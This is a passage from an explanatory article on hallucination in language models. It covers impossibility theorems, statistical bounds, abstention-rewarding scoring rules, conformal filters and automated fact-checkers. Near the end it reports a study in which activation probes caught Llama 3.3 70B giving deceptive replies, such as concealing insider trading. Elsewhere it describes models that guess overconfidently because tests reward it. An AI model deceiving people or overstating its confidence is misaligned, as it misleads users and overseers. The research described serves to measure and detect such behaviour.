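The impossibility depends on the model having infinitely many possible outputs. If *G* is finite, a detector can report a hallucination until every statement it has found in *G* has appeared among the truths. This works for any list of candidates, including when *G* is a single reply or the output of a chatbot that limits the length of both prompts and replies, although the wait could be extremely long. The theorem gives a reason why true examples are weak evidence against a model that asserts too much, but it doesn't show that any particular false statement will escape detection.

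### What labelled falsehoods add

Gold had already shown that false examples make identification much easier. If the learner eventually receives every statement, true or false, with a correct label, it can name the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate before the true one disagrees with some label, so the learner eventually drops it. This works for every list of candidates.

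Karbasi and colleagues proved that correct labels also make detection possible for every list. Their detector reports a hallucination as soon as the model asserts a statement labelled false. It ignores truths that the model never outputs, because leaving something out isn't hallucinating. A report of a hallucination is final, but the detector may later have to revise a verdict of "no hallucination". The labels therefore make it possible to refute the claim that a model never hallucinates.

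This detector never uses the list of candidates, so it learns nothing general about truth. It compares the model's statements with the labels, so someone has to correctly label every false statement the model might make. Anyone who could do that would already have a test of truth, which is the circularity Sextus described.

Karbasi and colleagues regard their result as support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's outputs. The result does show that false examples carry information that true ones lack. But human raters examine only a small share of possible outputs, and they make mistakes. If someone labels even one true statement false, the detector permanently rejects every model that outputs that statement, including models that output only true statements.

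A mistake among supposedly true examples can be just as damaging. Li and colleagues consider a world in which every statement except one is true. A learner can find the exception by naming the first statement, in a fixed ordering, that hasn't appeared yet. But if the stream of examples may contain one mistake, it could include the exception. Every statement would then appear, whichever one is false, so no learner could succeed.

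### Generating truths without identifying them

A language model doesn't need to identify the whole truth to avoid false statements. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced *generation in the limit*, in which a program receives true examples and must eventually output only new truths. They proved that a program can do this for any list of candidate sets, provided each set is infinite.

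For example, suppose one candidate is all the integers, and the others are the integers from 0 up, from −1 up, from −2 up and so on. A generator can output a positive number larger than any it has seen, which is true whichever candidate is right. But no learner can identify the right candidate, because every finite set of integers fits inside one of the smaller candidates. Karbasi and colleagues' theorem then implies that no detector can succeed from true examples either. It can therefore be possible to generate only truths even when no detector can learn from true examples whether a model does so.

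The general method also uses the order of the list. At step *t*, the generator takes the first *t* candidates and drops those that lack an example seen so far. From the rest, it picks the last candidate that lies inside every remaining candidate before it, and outputs a new member of that candidate. Eventually the true set also lies inside every remaining candidate before it, so the generator picks either the true set or a later candidate inside it. The output is then true, though the generator may be unable to identify the true set.

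The generator in the example does this by never outputting a negative number. Kleinberg and Fan Wei later found a method that eventually produces at least half of the truths, measured by their density in a fixed ordering. No method can guarantee more, because the opponent may reveal the other half first and the generator must not repeat them.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allowed a generator to keep making errors. They defined its *hallucination rate* as the long-run share of steps at which it fails to output a new truth. A generator that fails only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes 19 errors in the first million steps. It never stops making errors, but its hallucination rate is zero.

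For each rate above zero, up to 100%, Panigrahi and colleagues constructed a collection of candidates for which that is the lowest rate a generator can achieve. For one collection, an opponent can stop any given generator from ever producing a new truth.

Each of these collections is uncountable, so no list, even an infinite one, contains all its candidates. If each candidate has a finite description, the collection is countable, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem guarantees a generator that makes only finitely many errors. The error rates are therefore not estimates for chatbots. A low rate can also be misleading, because a generator may repeat one truth many times between different falsehoods. Panigrahi and colleagues found a similar range of rates when they banned repetition.

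Strauss and colleagues showed that tolerating errors can help when the opponent permanently withholds many truths. If the opponent reveals only 10% of the truths, the best earlier guarantee for a generator that eventually stops making errors was that it would produce at least 5% of them. Their generator takes occasional risks, at a rate that shrinks to zero, and produces at least 90%. But the game gives a reader no way to identify which outputs are false.

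### Ground truths designed to defeat a model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (January 2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli gave the best-known proof that language models must hallucinate. They represented the ground truth as a function *f* that gives one correct answer to each question. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from *f*. They proved that for every computable model there is a computable *f* on which it hallucinates.

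The proof is a diagonal argument. Number the versions of the model at successive stages of training 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all questions the same way. For question *i*, let *f* give an answer that differs from those of versions 0 to *i*. Version *n* is then wrong about every question from number *n* on, so every version is wrong about all but finitely many questions.

Suppose question 5 is "What is the capital of France?" and versions 0 to 5 all answer "Paris". The function *f* must then give another answer, such as "Lyon", so "Paris" counts as a hallucination under the theorem. The proof shows that no training method can learn every logically possible ground truth, much as Putnam showed that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Xu and colleagues inferred that real models must hallucinate too, because they took their formal world to be part of the real one. That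 doesn't follow, because the answers to people's questions don't change to contradict whatever a model outputs.

The construction yields some real questions that a given model gets wrong. They are about programs that run the model and then do the opposite of what it predicts. But these programs are contrived, like the ones that force a sound checker to abstain, and anyone can find the right answers by running them.

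A stronger argument uses a ground truth that doesn't depend on the model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that always answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a program halts. If the model were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of corrections would produce a procedure that decides the halting problem, which is impossible. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

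This proof is sound, but it applies only to models that never abstain. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also acknowledged that their main theorem doesn't cover models with access to outside knowledge, such as databases, because these models learn about *f* from sources other than training examples.

Mohsin and colleagues argued that a second model can't eliminate the errors of the first, because the same diagonal argument applies to the second. This is true if "eliminate" means removing every error under every possible ground truth. A second model could still correct most of the first model's errors about the actual world.

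Xu and colleagues also listed tasks that take too long for existing models. One is to write out every string of *n* letters that uses only *a* and *b*. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so a model with a limited number of steps can't finish the list when *n* is large. This limit doesn't depend on a contrived ground truth, but a model can avoid a false answer by replying that the list is too long.

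### An argument against fact-checking

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, argued that fact-checking can't eliminate hallucinations either. They assumed an ideal language model, itself a program, that responds perfectly to every prompt. A fact-checker edits an ordinary model's reply in steps until it matches the ideal model's. They claimed that if some fixed number of steps were always enough, the fact-checker could be used to decide whether any given program accepts any given input. No procedure can decide this, for much the same reason that none can decide whether a program halts.

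The argument fails because a perfect fact-checker exists under its own assumptions. If the ideal model is a program, the fact-checker can run it and replace the ordinary model's reply with the result in a single step. The proof goes wrong where it substitutes an arbitrary program for the ordinary model and treats a successful correction as a sign that the program accepted its input. A fact-checker can also correct the output of a program that rejected its input. Another problem is that Banerjee and colleagues define hallucination as any difference from the ideal reply, even one character, so a correct answer in different words would be a hallucination.

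The undecidability of halting does support a weaker conclusion, that the ideal model doesn't exist and no fact-checker can correct every answer about whether a program halts. It gives no reason to expect a fact-checker to miss a wrong date in a biography. Banerjee and colleagues also concluded that every stage of a model's work has a non-zero probability of producing a hallucination, but a proof of undecidability doesn't establish probabilities.

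### Infinitely many errors with a small probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) replied to both papers in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accepted that infinitely many errors are unavoidable, and strengthened Xu and colleagues' theorem by proving that there is a single ground truth for which every computable model gets infinitely many questions wrong. But they also proved that the probability of an error can be made as small as anyone likes.

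The two results are compatible because infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty correctly makes infinitely many errors, but it answers fewer than one in a million of the questions users ask incorrectly.

Suzuki and colleagues assume that the training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask, and that each comes with an acceptable answer. They make no assumption about the ground truth, which may even be uncomputable. They prove that, for any target error probability above zero, enough training data will, with high probability, produce a model that meets the target.

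Their proof uses a program that memorises the training answers and returns a blank for any new question. There are only finitely many questions up to any given length, and we can choose a length so that longer questions are rare. With enough data, the program has memorised the answers to nearly all the shorter questions that users are likely to ask.

The proof requires more than 10³⁰ training examples even if questions use only 26 letters and a space, and almost all have at most twenty characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better in the worst case. Calculating a sufficient number in advance also requires some knowledge of how long users' questions tend to be, though even without it, enough data will eventually bring the error below the target.

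Suzuki and colleagues conclude that people should blame hallucinations in practice on the data or the algorithm rather than on the diagonal argument. This convincingly answers anyone who treats Xu and colleagues' theorem as a forecast of error rates. But their result doesn't show that developers can obtain enough data, and its guarantee covers only users whose questions resemble the training questions. Someone who deliberately looks for rare questions could find errors every time.

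Whether the memorising program hallucinates depends on how blank replies are counted. Suzuki and colleagues count a blank reply as a hallucination unless a blank is an acceptable answer to the question. If a blank instead means "I do not know", the program never hallucinates, because every answer it gives comes from correct training data. It is then a sound checker that answers exactly the questions in its training data.

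## Statistical limits: rare facts, base rates and average guarantees

A proof that every checker fails on some question does not show how often a given checker fails. To estimate that rate, mathematicians have to make assumptions about which questions come up and how the answers are distributed.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert published what is now known as a no-free-lunch theorem about learning from examples. It shows that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over every way those cases could turn out.

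Suppose a checker has studied a million labelled statements and must now label two new ones true or false. There are four possible pairs of correct labels, and the checker can guess any of them. The table shows how many labels two of these guesses would get right in each case.

| Correct labels | Checker answers "true, true" | Checker answers "true, false" |
|---|---|---|
| true, true | 2 | 1 |
| true, false | 1 | 2 |
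| false, true | 1 | 0 |
| false, false | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The other two options also average one right answer out of two, the same as flipping a coin. The million examples make no difference, because all four sets of labels are consistent with them.

Giving the four sets equal weight is a strong assumption, even though it looks neutral. It treats the truth of each new statement as a fair coin toss, independent of everything the checker has seen. In such a world nobody could learn from experience. With 100 new statements, any given list of answers gets 60 or more right for fewer than 3% of the possible sets of labels, so the average gives very little weight to cases where a checker succeeds. Wolpert's average thus assumes that nature is almost certainly not regular, which is a stronger claim than Hume's argument that experience can't prove that it is.

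The theorem is therefore a poor way to predict error rates. But it does show that any checker that does better than random guessing does so because its assumptions happen to fit the world.

### Facts that appear once in training

Some facts are nearly as unpredictable as coin tosses. Knowing a million people's birthdays, for example, doesn't help anyone work out a stranger's. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied how often language models get such arbitrary facts wrong.

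Pretraining a language model to predict ordinary text produces a *base model*, which developers then train further to make a chatbot. Kalai and Vempala's result applies to *calibrated* models, which base models tend to be. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in ordinary text with that same probability on average.

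1. Some of the facts in ordinary text are missing from the training data. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. This method goes back to Alan Turing, and the reason it works is that if you remove one example from the data, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once.
2. A calibrated model gives roughly that much probability to statements it has not seen.
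3. If the facts are arbitrary, nothing in the data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of the probability in step 2 therefore goes to falsehoods.

In the simplest version, the following holds with a probability of at least 99% for *n* training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*.

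One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is a post about who ate what for lunch, and where. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. Article titles usually appear several times, and arithmetic follows rules, so the argument is no reason to expect errors about either. Language models have still invented many article titles, so those errors must have some other cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

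Kalai and Vempala assumed error-free training data and a world that doesn't change. They also assumed that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in ordinary text. This last assumption fails when someone eats the same lunch every day, and a model could learn that habit.

*Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions people draw from these bounds: that a calibrated model hallucinates at all, and that its hallucination rate is close to the share of missing facts. It also points out that without the assumption about frequencies, the bound guarantees nothing once the number of documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements per fact, which is a few hundred for birthdays. Even the full version is weak for birthdays, because each has 364 false alternatives and 300 ÷ 364 is 0.82.

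Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simulations. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen once. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases.

### From generating statements to classifying them

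Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a stronger bound by showing that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They imagined a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in ordinary text, and half are errors, drawn with equal chances from all plausible errors. Let *V* be the number of valid statements and *E* the number of errors. Any language model can take the test if we count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. The inequality is

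error rate of the model ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *δ* measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total probability of those statements in ordinary text. The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately.

1. Suppose the model gives an error a probability above 1/*E*. That error makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it occurs there.
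2. Suppose valid statements that make up a share *b* of ordinary text fall at or below the threshold. They make up *b*/2 of the test. The model gives everything at or below the threshold a total probability of at least *b* − *δ*. Valid statements can account for at most *V*/*E* of this, since there are *V* of them with at most 1/*E* each. The rest, at least *b* − *δ* − *V*/*E*, consists of errors.
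3. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

Suppose ordinary text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the training data cover 800 of them. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model gives each birthday it has seen a probability of 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people. Each gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the model classifies them all as errors. It is wrong about the 200 true ones, which make up 10% of the test. Its miscalibration is zero, so the inequality gives an error rate of at least 20% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%.

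Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by one suitable number would improve its predictions, and pretraining adjusts the model to make improvements of that kind.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that answer questions and may abstain. Let *s* be the share of the *N* training examples that answer a question no other example answers, and let *E* now be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

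error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

A calibrated model trained on a billion examples about birthdays, 20% of which appear only once, must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. This bound is nearly exact, because a program that memorises the answers it has seen and guesses the rest is calibrated and has an error rate of at most about 20%. These rates apply to questions that come up as often as they do in the training data, not to a list in which every person appears once.

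The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), uses the fact that a trained model can't depend on answers it never saw. One can therefore treat those answers as random draws made after training. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the proof averages over possible answers, but only for facts where that average is reasonable.

Other errors occur because a model is unsuited to its task. Older language models chose each word based only on the two words before it. Such a model can't distinguish "He lost it and was completely out of" from "She lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the two openings are equally common, and the first must continue with "his mind" and the second with "her mind", the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

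### Why the bound does not apply to systems that abstain

Suppose we change the birthday model so that it outputs "I do not know" 20% of the time instead of guessing. It then generates no falsehoods. The inequality still holds, but *δ* rises from zero to 0.2 because the training text in this example never contains "I do not know". The lower bound on the error rate becomes negative, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

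Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. For example, a system with a database of answers and a calculator can avoid them by abstaining whenever neither can answer the question. But by Imamura's theorem, no sound program that always finishes can answer every question.

Adding abstentions to the training text would not be enough. A calibrated model would learn to abstain as often as the writers of that text did, but the questions it can't answer differ from the ones they couldn't.

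### Scoring rules that reward abstention

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but most tests of language models discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, though it made almost four times as many errors.

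Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer scores one point and an abstention scores zero. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. Someone who is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points from answering. That is a gain of 0.2 points at 80% confidence and a loss of 0.2 at 70%, so answering beats abstaining only above 75%. If we apply this penalty to the SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini averages −0.46 points per question and o4-mini −2.10. Both would have scored higher by never answering, although their prompts didn't mention the penalty.

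Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models of late 2025 with the rule stated in the question. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, which means they were overconfident.

The same experiment showed how a scoring rule can affect which safeguards developers adopt. It tested a safeguard that had a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with a stated penalty of one point per error, it raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

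A scoring rule can reward a model for using its confidence well, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that this doesn't ensure the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found that smaller models may not follow the stated threshold at all. In 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. In eight other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the change was between −0.6 and +4.8 points.

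Prompt wording also mattered in another experiment. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 other prompts, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify questions it would answer incorrectly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting the rate together with accuracy on attempted questions, for questions of similar difficulty.

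### Base rates

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate checker to flag claims that look false. How likely a flagged claim is to be false depends on the base rate, the share of false claims among all the claims checked.

Suppose a checker flags 90% of false claims and passes 90% of true ones. If 5% of 10,000 claims are false, it flags 450 of the 500 false claims and 950 of the 9,500 true ones. Only 32% of the 1,400 flagged claims are false. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

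| Base rate | False claims flagged | False claims missed | True claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are false | Share of passed claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 200 | 800 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 950 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 999 | 0.9% | 0.01% |

Every row uses the same checker, which flags 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones, so a warning always multiplies the odds that a claim is false by nine. Those odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19 when 5% of claims are false, and from 1:99 to 9:99 when 1% are.

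If a language model improves and its checker doesn't, a smaller share of the checker's warnings will be justified. Suppose the checker passes 90% of true claims and a third of its warnings are justified when the model's error rate is 5%. If the error rate drops to 1%, only one in twelve warnings will be justified. To keep the share at a third, the checker would have to pass about 98% of true claims. The share may fall further in practice if the remaining errors are subtler and the checker catches a smaller fraction of them.

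The checker can still save work. At a base rate of 5%, someone who reviews only the 1,400 flagged claims will find 450 of the 500 errors, provided they recognise them. At 1%, they have to review twelve flagged claims for each error they find, instead of three.

Overall accuracy does not reflect any of this. The checker classifies 90% of claims correctly at every base rate, but at a base rate of 5%, a program that never flags anything classifies 95% correctly.

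### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, lets users choose an error rate in advance. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to the factual claims in a language model's answers. Suppose a developer wants 90% of answers to contain no false claims. A simple version of the method works as follows.

1. Collect 99 answers as a calibration set, and have people label every claim in them as true or false.
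2. Have a program give each claim a confidence score.
3. For each answer, write down the highest score that any of its false claims received, or zero if it has none. Deleting every claim with that score or lower would leave only true claims.
4. Sort the 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below the cut-off.

If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its number from step 3 is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them. So it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the cut-off, and if it is, step 5 removes every false claim.

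This argument holds even if the scores are useless, but the cut-off will then be so high that the method deletes most true claims as well. The method can even meet its target by deleting everything, so users have to check how many claims remain as well as the guarantee.

The 90% is an average over answers and over possible calibration sets. With only 99 calibration answers, a cut-off could easily be right for 87% or 93% of new answers. The average can also hide large differences between subjects. Suppose 90% of questions are about history and 10% about medicine. If the filtered answers are free of falsehoods 95% of the time in history and 45% of the time in medicine, the overall rate is still the guaranteed 90%.

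The guarantee also requires that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Statisticians call this condition *exchangeability*, which means that the new case is equally likely to have appeared anywhere in the sequence. If half the users start asking about medicine, the rate in the example drops to 70%, even with the same model, scores and cut-off. The condition can also fail when a developer updates the model or when someone searches for questions that get past the filter.

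Moon's experiments include a similar failure, with a threshold set by a simpler method that has no conformal guarantee. Moon used labelled answers to trivia questions to convert models' confidence into probabilities of being right. The models then answered questions from another collection, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, whenever that probability exceeded 75%. They answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had always abstained, so fewer than 75% of their answers were right. When the collections were swapped, the threshold was too cautious. A developer who has labelled answers from only one collection can't tell whether the threshold will be too lax or too cautious on another without labelling some of the new answers too.

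## Experiments with automated checkers

A conformal filter needs a confidence score for each claim, and the score helps only if false claims tend to score lower than true ones. Researchers have tried to derive such scores from four sources, each of which misses a different kind of falsehood: documents found by a search, a model's repeated answers to the same question, the numbers inside the model, and a second model's assessment of the claim.

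### Evidence from a search

Most checkers of ordinary claims work roughly as follows.

1. Split the text into separate claims. "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" becomes two.
2. Search for documents about each claim.
3. Give a language model the claim and the best passages, and ask whether they support the claim, refute it or leave it open.
4. Flag the claims that lack support.

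In 2018 James Thorne and colleagues published FEVER, a collection of 185,445 claims that people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. The best system they tested labelled 51% of the test claims correctly, or 32% if it also had to find the right evidence. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, which uses Google searches to check long answers by language models. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE gave the same verdict as paid human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76 and the annotators correct in 19. The comparison somewhat favours SAFE, because it could search the web while the annotators had checked the claims against Wikipedia.

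Errors can enter when a checker splits a text into claims. A claim such as "She resigned a year later" can't be checked without the sentence before it. SAFE also discards claims that it rates as irrelevant to the question, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites the criticism that this removes many checkable claims. A checker can't flag a false claim it has discarded. *EAVer* (2026) therefore scores the splitting separately, by comparing a checker's claims with a reference list. It also reports the *false support rate*, the share of unsupported claims that the checker labels as supported.

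The search is a larger source of error. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine systems on four collections of claims. On AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims with evidence from the web, retrieved passages raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 open model, from 64% to 71%. On ClimateCheck, where the claims come from social media and the evidence from 394,000 scientific abstracts, retrieved passages lowered its accuracy from 54% to 35%. The posts and the abstracts share few words, so the search often returned passages that misled the model. A frontier model also did worse with retrieved evidence than without it.

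Usmanova and colleagues found that two Llama models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate when given evidence chosen by human annotators instead of the retrieved passages. They concluded that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, and at first let it search only a small store of annotated evidence. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. When the model searched the full collections, which include some twenty million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model plan questions or choose its own searches didn't recover the loss.

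With the small stores, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, even though the model had been given all the evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of the 33. It gave definite verdicts on the other 18, but rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts overturned those verdicts.

One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model's output described this as refuting the claim but gave the verdict as "supported". A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it found no supporting passage. Ten other models, given fixed sets of passages, also abstained and had verdicts overturned, so the problem isn't limited to one model.

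Even a checker without these faults would report only what its sources support. If a newspaper prints a false story about a minister and twenty websites copy it, a search finds twenty-one pages that support the story. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a checker's verdicts depend on which source of facts it receives. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that checking a claim against the source it cites is weaker still, because that source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

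Huang and colleagues built a checker for long research reports that looks beyond the cited sources. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, and asks follow-up questions about each one instead of relying on short extracts. On their own benchmark, it was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE. That margin may overstate its advantage, because checkers of this kind also proposed corrections to the benchmark's labels. Reading more widely makes a checker more likely to find a dissenting source, but it still has to determine which source is correct.

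### Agreement among repeated answers

A checker can work without documents by asking a model the same question several times. The model's answers tend to vary more when it is guessing than when it has learned the fact. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues based a measure called *semantic entropy* on this difference, published in *Nature* in 2024.

1. Sample several answers to the question, for example ten.
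2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. Let *p* be the share of answers in each group, and add up −*p* log₂ *p* over the groups.

If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero. If six answers give the year 1998, three give 1999 and one gives 2001, it is about 1.3 bits. If all ten answers differ, it is 3.3 bits. The checker flags answers whose entropy is above a cut-off.

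Farquhar and colleagues tested six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions in subjects including trivia, biology and arithmetic. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy based on wording instead of meaning, and guessing would give 50%.

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats. A model that has learned a popular myth from its training text may state it ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues recognised this and claimed to detect only arbitrary errors, which they called confabulations. The measure can also flag correct answers as errors when a request has many right answers, such as "Name a city in France".

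The simplest version of this idea is the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on Gemini 3 Pro, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. If the model was about as accurate in the runs that penalised wrong answers as in the others, their figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 25% of questions to about 6%, the questions on which it gave the same wrong answer twice.

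Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one. Jannik Kossen and colleagues found in 2024 that a simple classifier could estimate semantic entropy from the numbers inside a model as it produced a single answer. The classifier was less accurate than sampling but needed much less computation. Like sampling, it can miss false answers that the model gives consistently, because it estimates how much the answers would vary and not whether they are true.

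### The model's internal activations

Some researchers have trained classifiers to label statements as true or false directly from a language model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

1. Collect sentences that people have labelled true or false.
2. Run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last word.
3. Fit a classifier that separates the activations of the true sentences from those of the false ones.
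4. Apply the classifier to the activations of new sentences.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an influential version in 2023. Their sentences covered six subjects, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained the classifier on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model.

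A classifier that works on a new subject may still fail on a new form of sentence. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that classifiers of this kind lost most of their accuracy on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not in Germany". In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced the failure to two patterns in the activations. The first can be pictured as a number that is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and the second as the same number with its sign reversed in negated sentences.

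| Sentence | Truth | Truth, reversed by "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Germany | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Germany | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Training a classifier only on sentences without "not" gives it no basis for choosing between the two numbers. If it uses their sum, it classifies the training sentences perfectly but can't tell true negated sentences from false ones. Bürger and colleagues solved this problem by training on both kinds of sentence, and classified simple statements with 94% accuracy, but the solution depended on someone having noticed the problem. Also in 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that classifiers trained to detect errors on one set of questions often failed on sets that required different skills.

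Labeling statements as true or false takes a lot of work, and Karbasi and colleagues' theorems suggest that examples of falsehoods matter most. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels by searching for any pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, as truth does. Many other patterns do too, as Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023. When they added an irrelevant word, such as "banana", to a random half of the questions, the method often detected the word instead of the truth.

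A classifier on activations can at best recover what the model has learned. If the model learned a falsehood from its training text, its activations may be the same as for a truth. The method is more promising for detecting when a model outputs something that its activations represent as false. Neither a search nor a comparison of repeated answers checks for this mismatch. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested classifiers on Llama 3.3 70B in situations that led it to deceive, such as concealing insider trading. When the cut-off was set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the classifiers caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive replies. The method requires access to the activations, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

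### A second model as judge

Older automatic scores counted the words that an answer shared with a reference answer. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) points out that these scores don't measure whether an answer is correct. "The minister met the ambassador" and "The minister never met the ambassador" contradict each other but differ by only one word. Researchers now often give a language model the question, the answer and perhaps some evidence, and ask it to judge the answer.

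Model judges often agree with people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, and compared two model judges with 320 human labels. Both judges matched about 82% of the labels. Both also scored 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and is zero at chance level and one for perfect agreement. They agreed least with the human labels on what happened to the disputed claim, with kappas of 0.52 and 0.40, and the human annotators also agreed least with each other on that question.

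Checking one model's answers with a second model helps most when the two make different errors. If both were trained on similar text, they may have learned the same myth, in which case the second model marks it as true.

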